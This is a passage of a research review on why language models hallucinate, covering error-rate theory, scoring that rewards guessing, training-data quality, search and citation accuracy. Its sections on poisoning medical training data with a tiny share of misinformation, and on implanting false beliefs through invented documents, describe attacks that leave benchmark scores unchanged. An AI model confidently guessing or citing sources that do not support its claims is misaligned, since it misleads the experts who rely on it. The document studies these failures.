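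The same paper also derives a more general result, which covers errors other than forgotten dates. It uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. Any language model can sort them by labeling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. Correct spelling is easy to tell from incorrect spelling, so the minimum error rate when writing is close to zero. But a model can't tell an unknown person's true birthday from false ones, so it sorts them wrongly half the time and must be wrong nearly all the time when it writes one.

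The 20% figure applies to questions in the same mix as the training text, where famous people come up most. Experts ask a different mix of questions. If most of them concern facts that appear in that text once or never, a model that always answers could have a far higher error rate.

### Objections to the theory

The argument's most important limit is that it covers only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline, and a model that always declined would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, but users have no reason to mind that. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though it expects accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

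In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts a rise, but a simple reading of it would suggest one twice as steep. The result is still consistent with the formula, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. However, it means the share of facts seen once is a poor estimate of how often a real model will be wrong.

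In their other experiment, they deliberately made calibration worse. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies and, near the end of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination in the biographies it wrote fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving but did not get worse. With two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The results support the idea that making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination, but they don't yet show how to build better models.

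The theory also treats only facts that appear once in the training text as at risk of error, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed far more than one exposure to store facts well. Facts that appear five or ten times are therefore at risk too, and the true error rate could be well above the theoretical minimum.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the formula based on facts seen once has trouble explaining invented references, which have been among the most notorious hallucinations. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as journal pages, reference lists and its authors' websites, so few papers should count as seen once. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. That is plausible, but it attributes the errors to poor storage or recall, which the formula does not cover, rather than to missing facts.

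A more technical objection, from *Innovation* (2026), is that one of the 2023 version's bounds guarantees nothing once the training text exceeds a certain size, unless one makes an extra assumption about the probabilities of the facts. *Innovation* derives other lower bounds to complement it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. The researchers examined ten popular tests, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

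A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a tester wants a model to answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right. The penalty should then be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which makes the average score for answering

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *t*/(1 − *t*), that is, when *p* is greater than *t*. Consider an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

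| Answer only if more than … sure | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A doctor checking a dose would presumably want it to answer only when its chance of being right is much higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in an exam.

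To show how ordinary grading discourages caution, they tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. The model answers each question twice and then compares its answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and if not, it declines. The results are for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct: without → with safeguard | Wrong: without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
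| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

*Shares of wrong answers calculated from published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a point.*

For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would see a 10-point drop and leave the safeguard out.

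The experiment also shows that stating the penalty is not enough. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models declined more often, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Comparing two answers also works less well on the kind of question that experts often ask. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, so a model that gives each of them once would decline even though both are right. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 ways of estimating a model's confidence. They scored each method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The best method scored 0.64 on questions with a single right answer and 0.39 on versions of the same questions with several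 right answers. The score for asking the models to state their own confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. All 16 methods also did worse when the test included questions too vague to answer without clarification.

### Has training for reasoning increased hallucination?

Training with verifiable rewards can have the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests. If a program gives a reward of 1 for the correct year and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong year. When one of eight guesses is right, training reinforces that guess and makes the model less likely to decline to answer. A developer can avoid this by rewarding abstention or penalising errors, but the simplest version of the method does neither.

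In OpenAI's April 2025 results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the reasoning model o3 answered 33% of the questions wrong and the smaller o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%, because it attempted more questions, which raised both its correct and wrong rates. Since o1 was itself a reasoning model, the comparison doesn't show what training for reasoning does in general.

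The next generation declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had slightly lower accuracy but made far fewer errors because it often declined. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the questions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so it had previously declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

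As of late 2026, the best reasoning models hallucinate much less than those of 2025 and recall more facts. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon answers only about 5 questions in 100 incorrectly. Models still vary widely, and Calderon and colleagues describe the research on thinking and factual accuracy as contested, with some studies reporting better accuracy and others more hallucination. The most likely explanation is that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored, while the rest of their training determines what they do when they can't recall one.

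### When a familiar name prevents a model from declining

Anthropic's interpretability team found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers a question or declines (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes declining and is active by default when a user asks a question. Another group becomes active when the model processes a well-known name, and it suppresses the first group.

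When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for known names suppressed the features for declining to answer, and the model answered "basketball." When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the features for declining stayed active and the model declined to answer. The researchers then activated the features for known names while asking about Batkin, and the model answered that he plays chess.

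This suggests how an ordinary hallucination can arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, although it could not recall one of his papers. Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models in 2024. They could make the models decline to answer or invent details by changing these features.

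The researchers changed the features and the answers changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they studied short questions and fairly small models, and the tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so some hallucinations may start differently.

If the mechanism is common, though, it would cause the most trouble with things whose names are better known than their details. Models in Li's test, for example, often got founding years wrong even for famous things. Specialists often ask about such details. A historian is more likely to ask about the minor clauses of a well-known treaty than about a treaty absent from the model's training data.

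### Short questions and long answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words. Experts mostly read explanations several paragraphs long, and a model that gives a fact correctly in a short answer may get it wrong in a longer explanation.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with 3,000 questions on 600 topics, half of them popular and half obscure. They put each question to 16 open models twice, once by itself and once as part of a longer query that asked for five facts about the topic. In one example, a model had to give the dates of a war that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. In the longer answer, it wrote 241 AD.

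All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time than when they covered the same facts in a long answer. Each model was right both times or wrong both times on roughly three quarters of the facts. On most of the others, it was right in the short answer and wrong in the long one, so it must have been able to recall those facts but failed to do so in the long answer.

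Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with position, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Errors also tended to come in runs. The next fact was right only 24% of the time after three wrong facts in a row, compared with 57% after four right ones.

ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors leading to further errors, which would fit the harm that false facts do during thinking. But the runs have a simpler explanation too. A model that gets four facts right is probably writing about a popular topic, and one that gets three wrong is probably writing about an obscure one. The fall with position might also partly reflect the order of the questions, if those that come later tend to ask about more obscure details. The comparison between short and long answers doesn't have these problems, so it is the most convincing result.

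The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the best current ones surely make fewer such mistakes. But a long answer gives a model many chances to be wrong. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each has an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An expert who checks every claim will therefore find at least one error in nearly half of such answers, while someone who tests the model with single questions will find an error in about one of every 33.

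## What training on sources of mixed quality does to answers

A model can recall exactly what it learned and still be wrong if its training text contained the error. Suppose that 70 web pages give 1974 as the year a local museum opened, and 30 give 1968. A historian would look for the museum's records, but a model in training has only the pages, so its answer depends on which pages the developers kept, how often each one appears and whether anything in the text distinguishes the two groups.

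### What goes into the training text

Ettinger and colleagues give this breakdown of the text for Olmo 3's pretraining:

| Source | Share of the text | Tokens used per token available |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic documents | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Program code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers with mathematical notation | 0.9% | 2.4 |
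| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 |

*The last column divides the tokens in the training text by the tokens that remained after filtering.*

The developers trained the model on the available code an average of three times and on the mathematical web pages four or five times, but they left out part of Wikipedia. They chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing their test results. In the shorter second stage, about 39% of the text was mathematics or code. Another 14% was questions and answers, including 5.9 billion model-generated tokens based on Reddit discussions and 3 billion based on Wikipedia passages. In an older collection, Dolma v1.6, Reddit supplied 2.9% of the text and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.1%, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025).

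The web pages for Olmo 3 began as 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them, including spam, pages in languages other than English and pages full of symbols. Removing duplicates then cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. This step affects how much a popular claim counts in training, because it reduces a hundred exact copies of a page to one but may keep all of a hundred rewordings.

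A classifier then scored each page for quality. Its examples of good text came from conversations with AI assistants and from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things to laypeople. Its examples of poor text were ordinary web pages. Within each topic, Ettinger and colleagues dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A page that read like a helpful explanation could therefore appear more often in the training data, whether or not it was true.

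### Why a common claim has an advantage

Suppose nothing in the text distinguishes the pages that give 1974 from those that give 1968. If the model gives 1974 a probability of *p* and 1968 the rest, its average error over the 100 pages is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the same 70:30 split as the pages. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will answer 1974 every time. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it will answer 1968 three times in ten. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the same two outcomes and notes that this kind of training typically does not use a document's source or date.

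But a model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, which often contains clues to the source. If newspapers give 1974 and forum posts give 1968, the model can learn to predict a different year after each kind of prose. The calculation doesn't show which year the model will give in reply to a plain question.

### Which of two conflicting claims a model adopts

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models simply favor the most frequent claim in their training data. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the possible wrong ones combined.

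When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of that probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 49%, so it had no advantage. The models' preference then depended on how common the false rule was. When 60% of the solutions followed it, models rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, the figure rose to 90%.

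This is probably because a model can predict a correct solution from the problem but can't predict a random error. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one got 36% of the probability, when copying the frequencies would have given it 20%. The effect is modest, and the three smaller models didn't show it in the main test. Models also slightly favored the truth over one false rule of a different kind, so a consistent error isn't always as likely as the truth.

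Errors in the training data are more likely to produce a wrong answer for the museum's date than for a sum, because the true year is no more predictable than a false one. It still helps if the errors vary. If 40 pages give 1974 and another 60 each give a different wrong year, 1974 is still the most common answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, presented conflicting facts equally often but varied the style of the text. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each person's biography, with five texts for each version. After training on both versions, the model Llama 2 7B gave facts from newspaper-style text a higher probability than facts from novel-style text in 64% of comparisons and facts from social-media-style text in 61%. It also gave facts from correctly spelled text a higher probability than facts from badly spelled text in 60% of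 comparisons.

Li and colleagues suspected that the preference came from how often each style had agreed with other text in earlier training. To test this, they attributed claims to invented newspapers. In the training texts about some people, one group of newspapers agreed with most other texts. The model then favoured that group's claims about different people, for whom it had seen only two conflicting texts. Li and colleagues also reversed the preference for newspaper style by giving the novel-style version nine supporting texts for every one that supported the newspaper version.

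A model can learn roughly how reliable a source is from how well it agrees with other text. This works well where most writers are right, but in a field where most popular accounts repeat the same mistake, a lone accurate source would look unreliable.

Famous names seem to do little by themselves to make a model adopt a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model usually adopted such claims, used them in practical tasks and kept to them when a second model argued against them. Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference, but stating the claim clearly and consistently did.

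In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that models can learn to make more use of text tagged as useful. The two results could both be right, because a tag or a name helps if it predicts which claims will turn up again, and Slocum and colleagues' invented documents contained no rival claims that a famous name could help the model choose between.

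Training was less effective at instilling some false claims. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about the law. An enormous amount of consistent text supports basic physics, which is not true of most specialist findings.

Frequency is therefore a strong influence, but *LMEnt* (2025) also finds that it doesn't by itself determine which facts a model learns or forgets during training, and that when a fact appears may matter too. Repetition has a similar influence in documents given to the model as input. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that it can reverse a model's preference for more credible sources.

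### How junk text crowds out useful facts

Poor text can also do harm without contradicting anything. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and seven eighths from junk. The junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones, but they were drawn from 100 million other invented people. Most of these people never appeared in training, and the model had almost no chance to learn about them.

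| The other seven eighths of the text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None (useful text only) | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | 5% |
| Junk | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Junk, with a marker on useful text | 300 | 100% |
| The same 1,000 people repeated | 100 | 100% |

*Calculated from published reductions, relative to the first row.*

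Adding junk to the training data cut the knowledge a model stored to a twentieth, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Highly repetitive text did no harm, which suggests that repeating a million times that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* is less of a problem than including a million different product serial numbers.

The marker was one special token at the start of every useful biography, and it raised the stored knowledge from 5% to 50%. Nothing in the training explained what the token meant, but the model could learn that the facts after it tended to recur, so storing them reduced its error. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia.

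Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with real web pages. They put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary model's average score on ten tests after training on a third less text. Scrambled codes also worked in place of the names, so the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source.

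Putting the address of a trivia site before the questions in a common-sense test raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while putting the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. But training with site names raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam test, by only 0.2 points, and none of the ten tests measures recall of rare facts. So it is unclear how much of Allen-Zhu and Li's large gain carries over to the facts that specialists ask about.

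Later work also found that labeling training text does not always help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, but labels for quality or topic did not speed up training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports, from experiments with artificial languages, that such labels can make a model worse when the prompt is short. A model trained with labels has less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words, and many users write short prompts.

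### A small amount of medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) added false medical text to a training set. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard language tests.

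In a training set as large as Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens. The same amount can be a much larger share of the text on a single subject. If one token in 10,000 concerns a particular drug, and false text about that drug makes up 0.001% of the training set, then a tenth of the text about the drug is false. This would matter most for obscure treatments. Alber and colleagues found that specific drug names were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, a public training set.

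The experiment shows what an attacker could do, but it doesn't measure how much harm ordinary errors on the web cause. According to the review, the prompts were also adversarial, so answers to a patient's ordinary question might be less affected. The unchanged test scores matter more to the experts' complaint than the 4.8% does. A model can do well on general tests and still have learned something false about one treatment, and a specialist in that treatment is most likely to notice. Checking answers against a structured database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, but few fields have such a database.

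### Answers that match their sources and still disappoint experts

Even without false or malicious text in its training data, a model may reproduce its sources faithfully and still disappoint an expert, for instance because a popular simplification appears more often than the specialist account. Many school texts describe electrons as circling the nucleus like planets, while chemists describe them as spread over regions called orbitals. The planetary picture varies little between retellings, unlike random errors, which differ from one another. A quality filter that favors explanations for laypeople could give it still more weight.

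The preference for formal text has the opposite effect, and so does the large share of academic documents in Olmo 3's training text. Asking in technical language may well help a chemist get the specialist account, but matching the style doesn't always determine the answer. Li and colleagues' model still favoured newspaper-style facts when the test sentences imitated a novel.

Facts also go out of date. Olmo 3 appeared in late 2025, but the web pages in its training data end in December 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Even among pages from before the cut-off, outdated ones may far outnumber current ones. If people wrote 50 pages a year about a medical guideline for ten years, then 50 about its replacement in the first year, the new guideline would account for only 9% of the pages. A model that gave the most common answer in those pages would recommend the old treatment.

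A model could do better if the pages included their dates. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, claims came from numbered issues of an invented newspaper, and only the issues on one side of number 1,000 usually agreed with the majority. The model learned to favour those issues, although this required comparing numbers instead of recognising a name. In principle, a model could use dates in the same way to learn that later guidelines replace earlier ones.

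### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the expert view isn't in the training text at all. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) illustrate this with a study that the sociologist Harry Collins published in 2014. Collins had spent decades among the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space and time. Their detectors send laser light through tubes emptied of air. Collins sent a small group of these physicists a paper arguing that such detectors could not work as intended, and asked whether they would follow it up.

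The paper's author was a university physics professor, and one respondent called the paper professionally done, but all the respondents chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the same few people seemed to write and cite the journal's papers. The paper also resembled attacks on relativity that the field had stopped discussing long ago. Some respondents reacted to a style they could recognise but not easily define.

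Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups, which language models can't join. A model is given two well-written papers but little of the conversation that made one of them irrelevant. Identifying the fringe paper as unusual would not be enough, because new ideas are unusual too. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

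They give a more practical example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail. Those who knew a group with a working laser copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. The explanation appeared in print only later, and a model trained on every diagram published before then could still have given advice that didn't work.

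One objection to this argument is that much of what the physicists relied on leaves written traces, including an author's publications, a journal's standing and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar judgements from such traces. The physicists could also state many of their reasons when asked, and a model can learn from the published list. Finally, the 2014 study of how physicists judged a paper can't show that a current model would judge it differently. A better test would be to give a model a mixture of fringe and mainstream papers and compare its choices with the physicists'.

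Models also answer well when a dispute has left a clear written record. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all rejected the link. The researchers attribute this to the literature, to corrections by developers, or to both, and either would be enough to give users the right answer.

They also make a broader claim that is harder to defend, that models seem to get cleverer because people write down more solutions, not because the models reason better. The open mathematical problems that AI systems resolved in 2026 had no written solutions to copy. But this doesn't refute the narrower point about unwritten judgements, because a reader can check a proof using only what it contains, which isn't true of the physicists' decision to ignore a paper.

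### Why bad examples do less harm in code and mathematics

Training text also contains many broken programs and wrong sums, but developers can find many of them automatically. For one set of Python code, Ettinger and colleagues removed files with syntax errors and filtered the rest with a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. A language model then rewrote what remained. No similar program can remove pages on medieval history whose writers misread a charter.

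Developers who run short of good examples can also generate more. Starting from 7,500 competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar ones for each, with solutions written as Python programs. This doesn't work for a fact such as a museum's opening date, because developers can't generate new evidence of it. Later training with verifiable rewards can also correct mistakes that a model picked up from the web. A user who runs a faulty program may get an error message within seconds, but a reader of a faulty historical explanation gets no such warning.

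However, mathematical text offers no protection without such checks. Krestnikov's false rules were mathematical, and models trained on them usually did not favor correct rules over false ones. The same can happen with code, even when it runs. A program that stores passwords insecurely may pass every test of whether users can log in, and if enough tutorials store them that way, a model may learn to do so too. A security specialist would object to the resulting code for much the same reason as the historian.

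## What search and citations fix, and what they do not

Search corrects many short factual answers. For example, a model that never learned a museum's opening year may still find it on the web. Search is less reliable for long answers, where a citation often leads to a real page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks when a small local museum opened. The town's website has the answer: "The council bought the old mill in 1968 and opened the museum there six years later." The museum therefore opened in 1974.

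The model first writes a search query, which may already be wrong. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* (2026) points out that a mistaken name in the question makes a correct answer less likely. A user who confuses the museum with the one in the next town will get pages about the wrong museum. The search engine then returns a list of pages, which may leave out the town's website or rank it below several travel sites that give 1968.

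Many systems give the language model only part of each page. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used a typical method. They divided each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one. A small model turned the question and each window into vectors, and the program multiplied the vectors to score how well they matched. It kept only the highest-scoring window. If that window ends mid-sentence, just after "1968" for example, the language model never receives the rest of the sentence.

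The model then reads the selected passages. It may have the whole sentence and still answer 1968. While writing, it may add something from its training, such as a founder's name that none of the pages mention. Finally, it attaches citations, and it may cite the town's website for a sentence that came from a newspaper.

Citations can fail in more than one way. Reviewers for *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, checked whether each source was genuine and whether it contained the information. A citation could pass only one of these checks. For example, a real article might not mention the claim, or a link might lead to a different page from the one named but still contain the information.

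Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, repeat these steps and pass the results from one model to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They checked up to about 200 sentences from each part of three leading open systems against the text that part had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 4% of the extracts copied from single documents had lost important context, but 62% of the sentences that summarised several documents contained a mistake, as did 71% of those in the research notes.

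These rates count dropped citations as mistakes, so they are not rates of false statements. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the model that wrote the reports. About 31% of that model's errors were statements that its notes didn't support. In the rest, the notes supported the statement, but the model left out some or all of the citations or relied on a note that had none. Two simple changes, telling this model to avoid uncited notes and giving it original extracts instead of notes, improved citation support by about five percentage points. The grading was automatic and matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

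### How much search helps

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with and without search. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine.

| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: wrong | With search: correct | With search: wrong |
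|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% |

*Wrong answers calculated from published accuracy and the share of questions each model declined. They may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.*

GPT-5's accuracy is 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, but the two tests use different questions, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure how much search helps. Both sets of questions were chosen to be hard. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and many of the rest take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Without search, GPT-5 might have scored much lower on these questions than it did on the closed-book test, in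 which case search improves its accuracy by more than 22 points.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled less than half as much as Gemini 3 Pro, but with search it scored within 11 points of Gemini 3 Pro and gave slightly fewer wrong answers. So a model with a poor memory for obscure facts can still be a good research assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with good recall but weaker results when it used search.

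*HalluHard* puts the same questions to a model with and without search, which allows a better comparison. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions after each. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that domain experts reviewed the opening questions. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. Several newer versions of these models have since come out, so the percentages are probably out of date, but Claude's rate fell by about half on the same questions, which is good evidence that search helps.

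Another part of FACTS tests reading without search or recall. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and has to write a long answer using only that document. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 74%. GPT-5 scored 70% and Gemini 3 Pro 69%. If Illingworth attached his paper, the invented 27% was also a failure to stick to a supplied document.

### Citation precision and recall

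Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it:

- Citation recall = claims that the cited sources support / all claims that need a citation
- Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Consider an answer about the museum with five claims and four citations:

| Claim | Is it true? | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1968 | No, in 1974 | A travel blog | Yes, the blog gives 1968 |
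| It occupies a former mill | Yes | The town's website | Yes |
| A schoolteacher founded it | Yes | The museum's opening hours | No, the page doesn't mention the founder |
| It has 20,000 visitors a year | No, 2,000 | The tourist board | No, the page gives 2,000 |
| Entry is free | Yes | None | No citation |

The cited pages support two of the five claims, so recall is 40%. Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Three of the five claims are true, so factual accuracy is 60%. The wrong opening year raises both citation scores because the blog contains the same error, while the true statement about the schoolteacher lowers both because it has the wrong source.

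Studies define citation recall and precision differently, so their scores are hard to compare. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, also assigns a recall of zero to claims that need a citation but lack one. For precision, however, it requires only that the source support some key points of the statement. A lenient grader might accept the tourist board's page because it at least discusses visitor numbers, which would raise precision to 75%.

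### How often the cited page contains the claim

SourceCheckup, an automated test from researchers at Stanford University, measures how well the sources cited in a language model's medical answers support those answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the program writes questions like those on medical forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources. Its decisions matched the consensus of three US doctors 88% of the time, according to the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

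*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published by Wu, Wu and colleagues in 2025, covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement.

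The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% (0.7⁵) of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were. Two doctors could therefore try the same product and form very different opinions of its citations.

Journalists have run a similar test on news, organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and found a significant problem in 45% of them (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2025).

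That figure covers several kinds of problem, including missing context and opinions presented as facts. EBU (2025) found major inaccuracies in 20% of answers. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives the example of an assistant that still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. ASIS International reports that 31% of answers had problems with sources. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers and the other three assistants in less than 25%, so much of the overall result came from one product.

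The journalists knew their own organisations' reporting, so they could readily notice when an assistant misrepresented it. They also had a stake in how technology companies use their work, which may have made them stricter. On questions about BBC news, 51% of answers had significant problems in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the EBU study that October.

#### Research agents in 2026

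In a newer study, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and asked them to write research reports. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model did the second and third checks, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to adjust it.

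| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |

Nearly every link from these models works, and most lead to a relevant page, but the page supports the sentence only about half to three quarters of the time. An expert who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would therefore overestimate how well the sources support the answer. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

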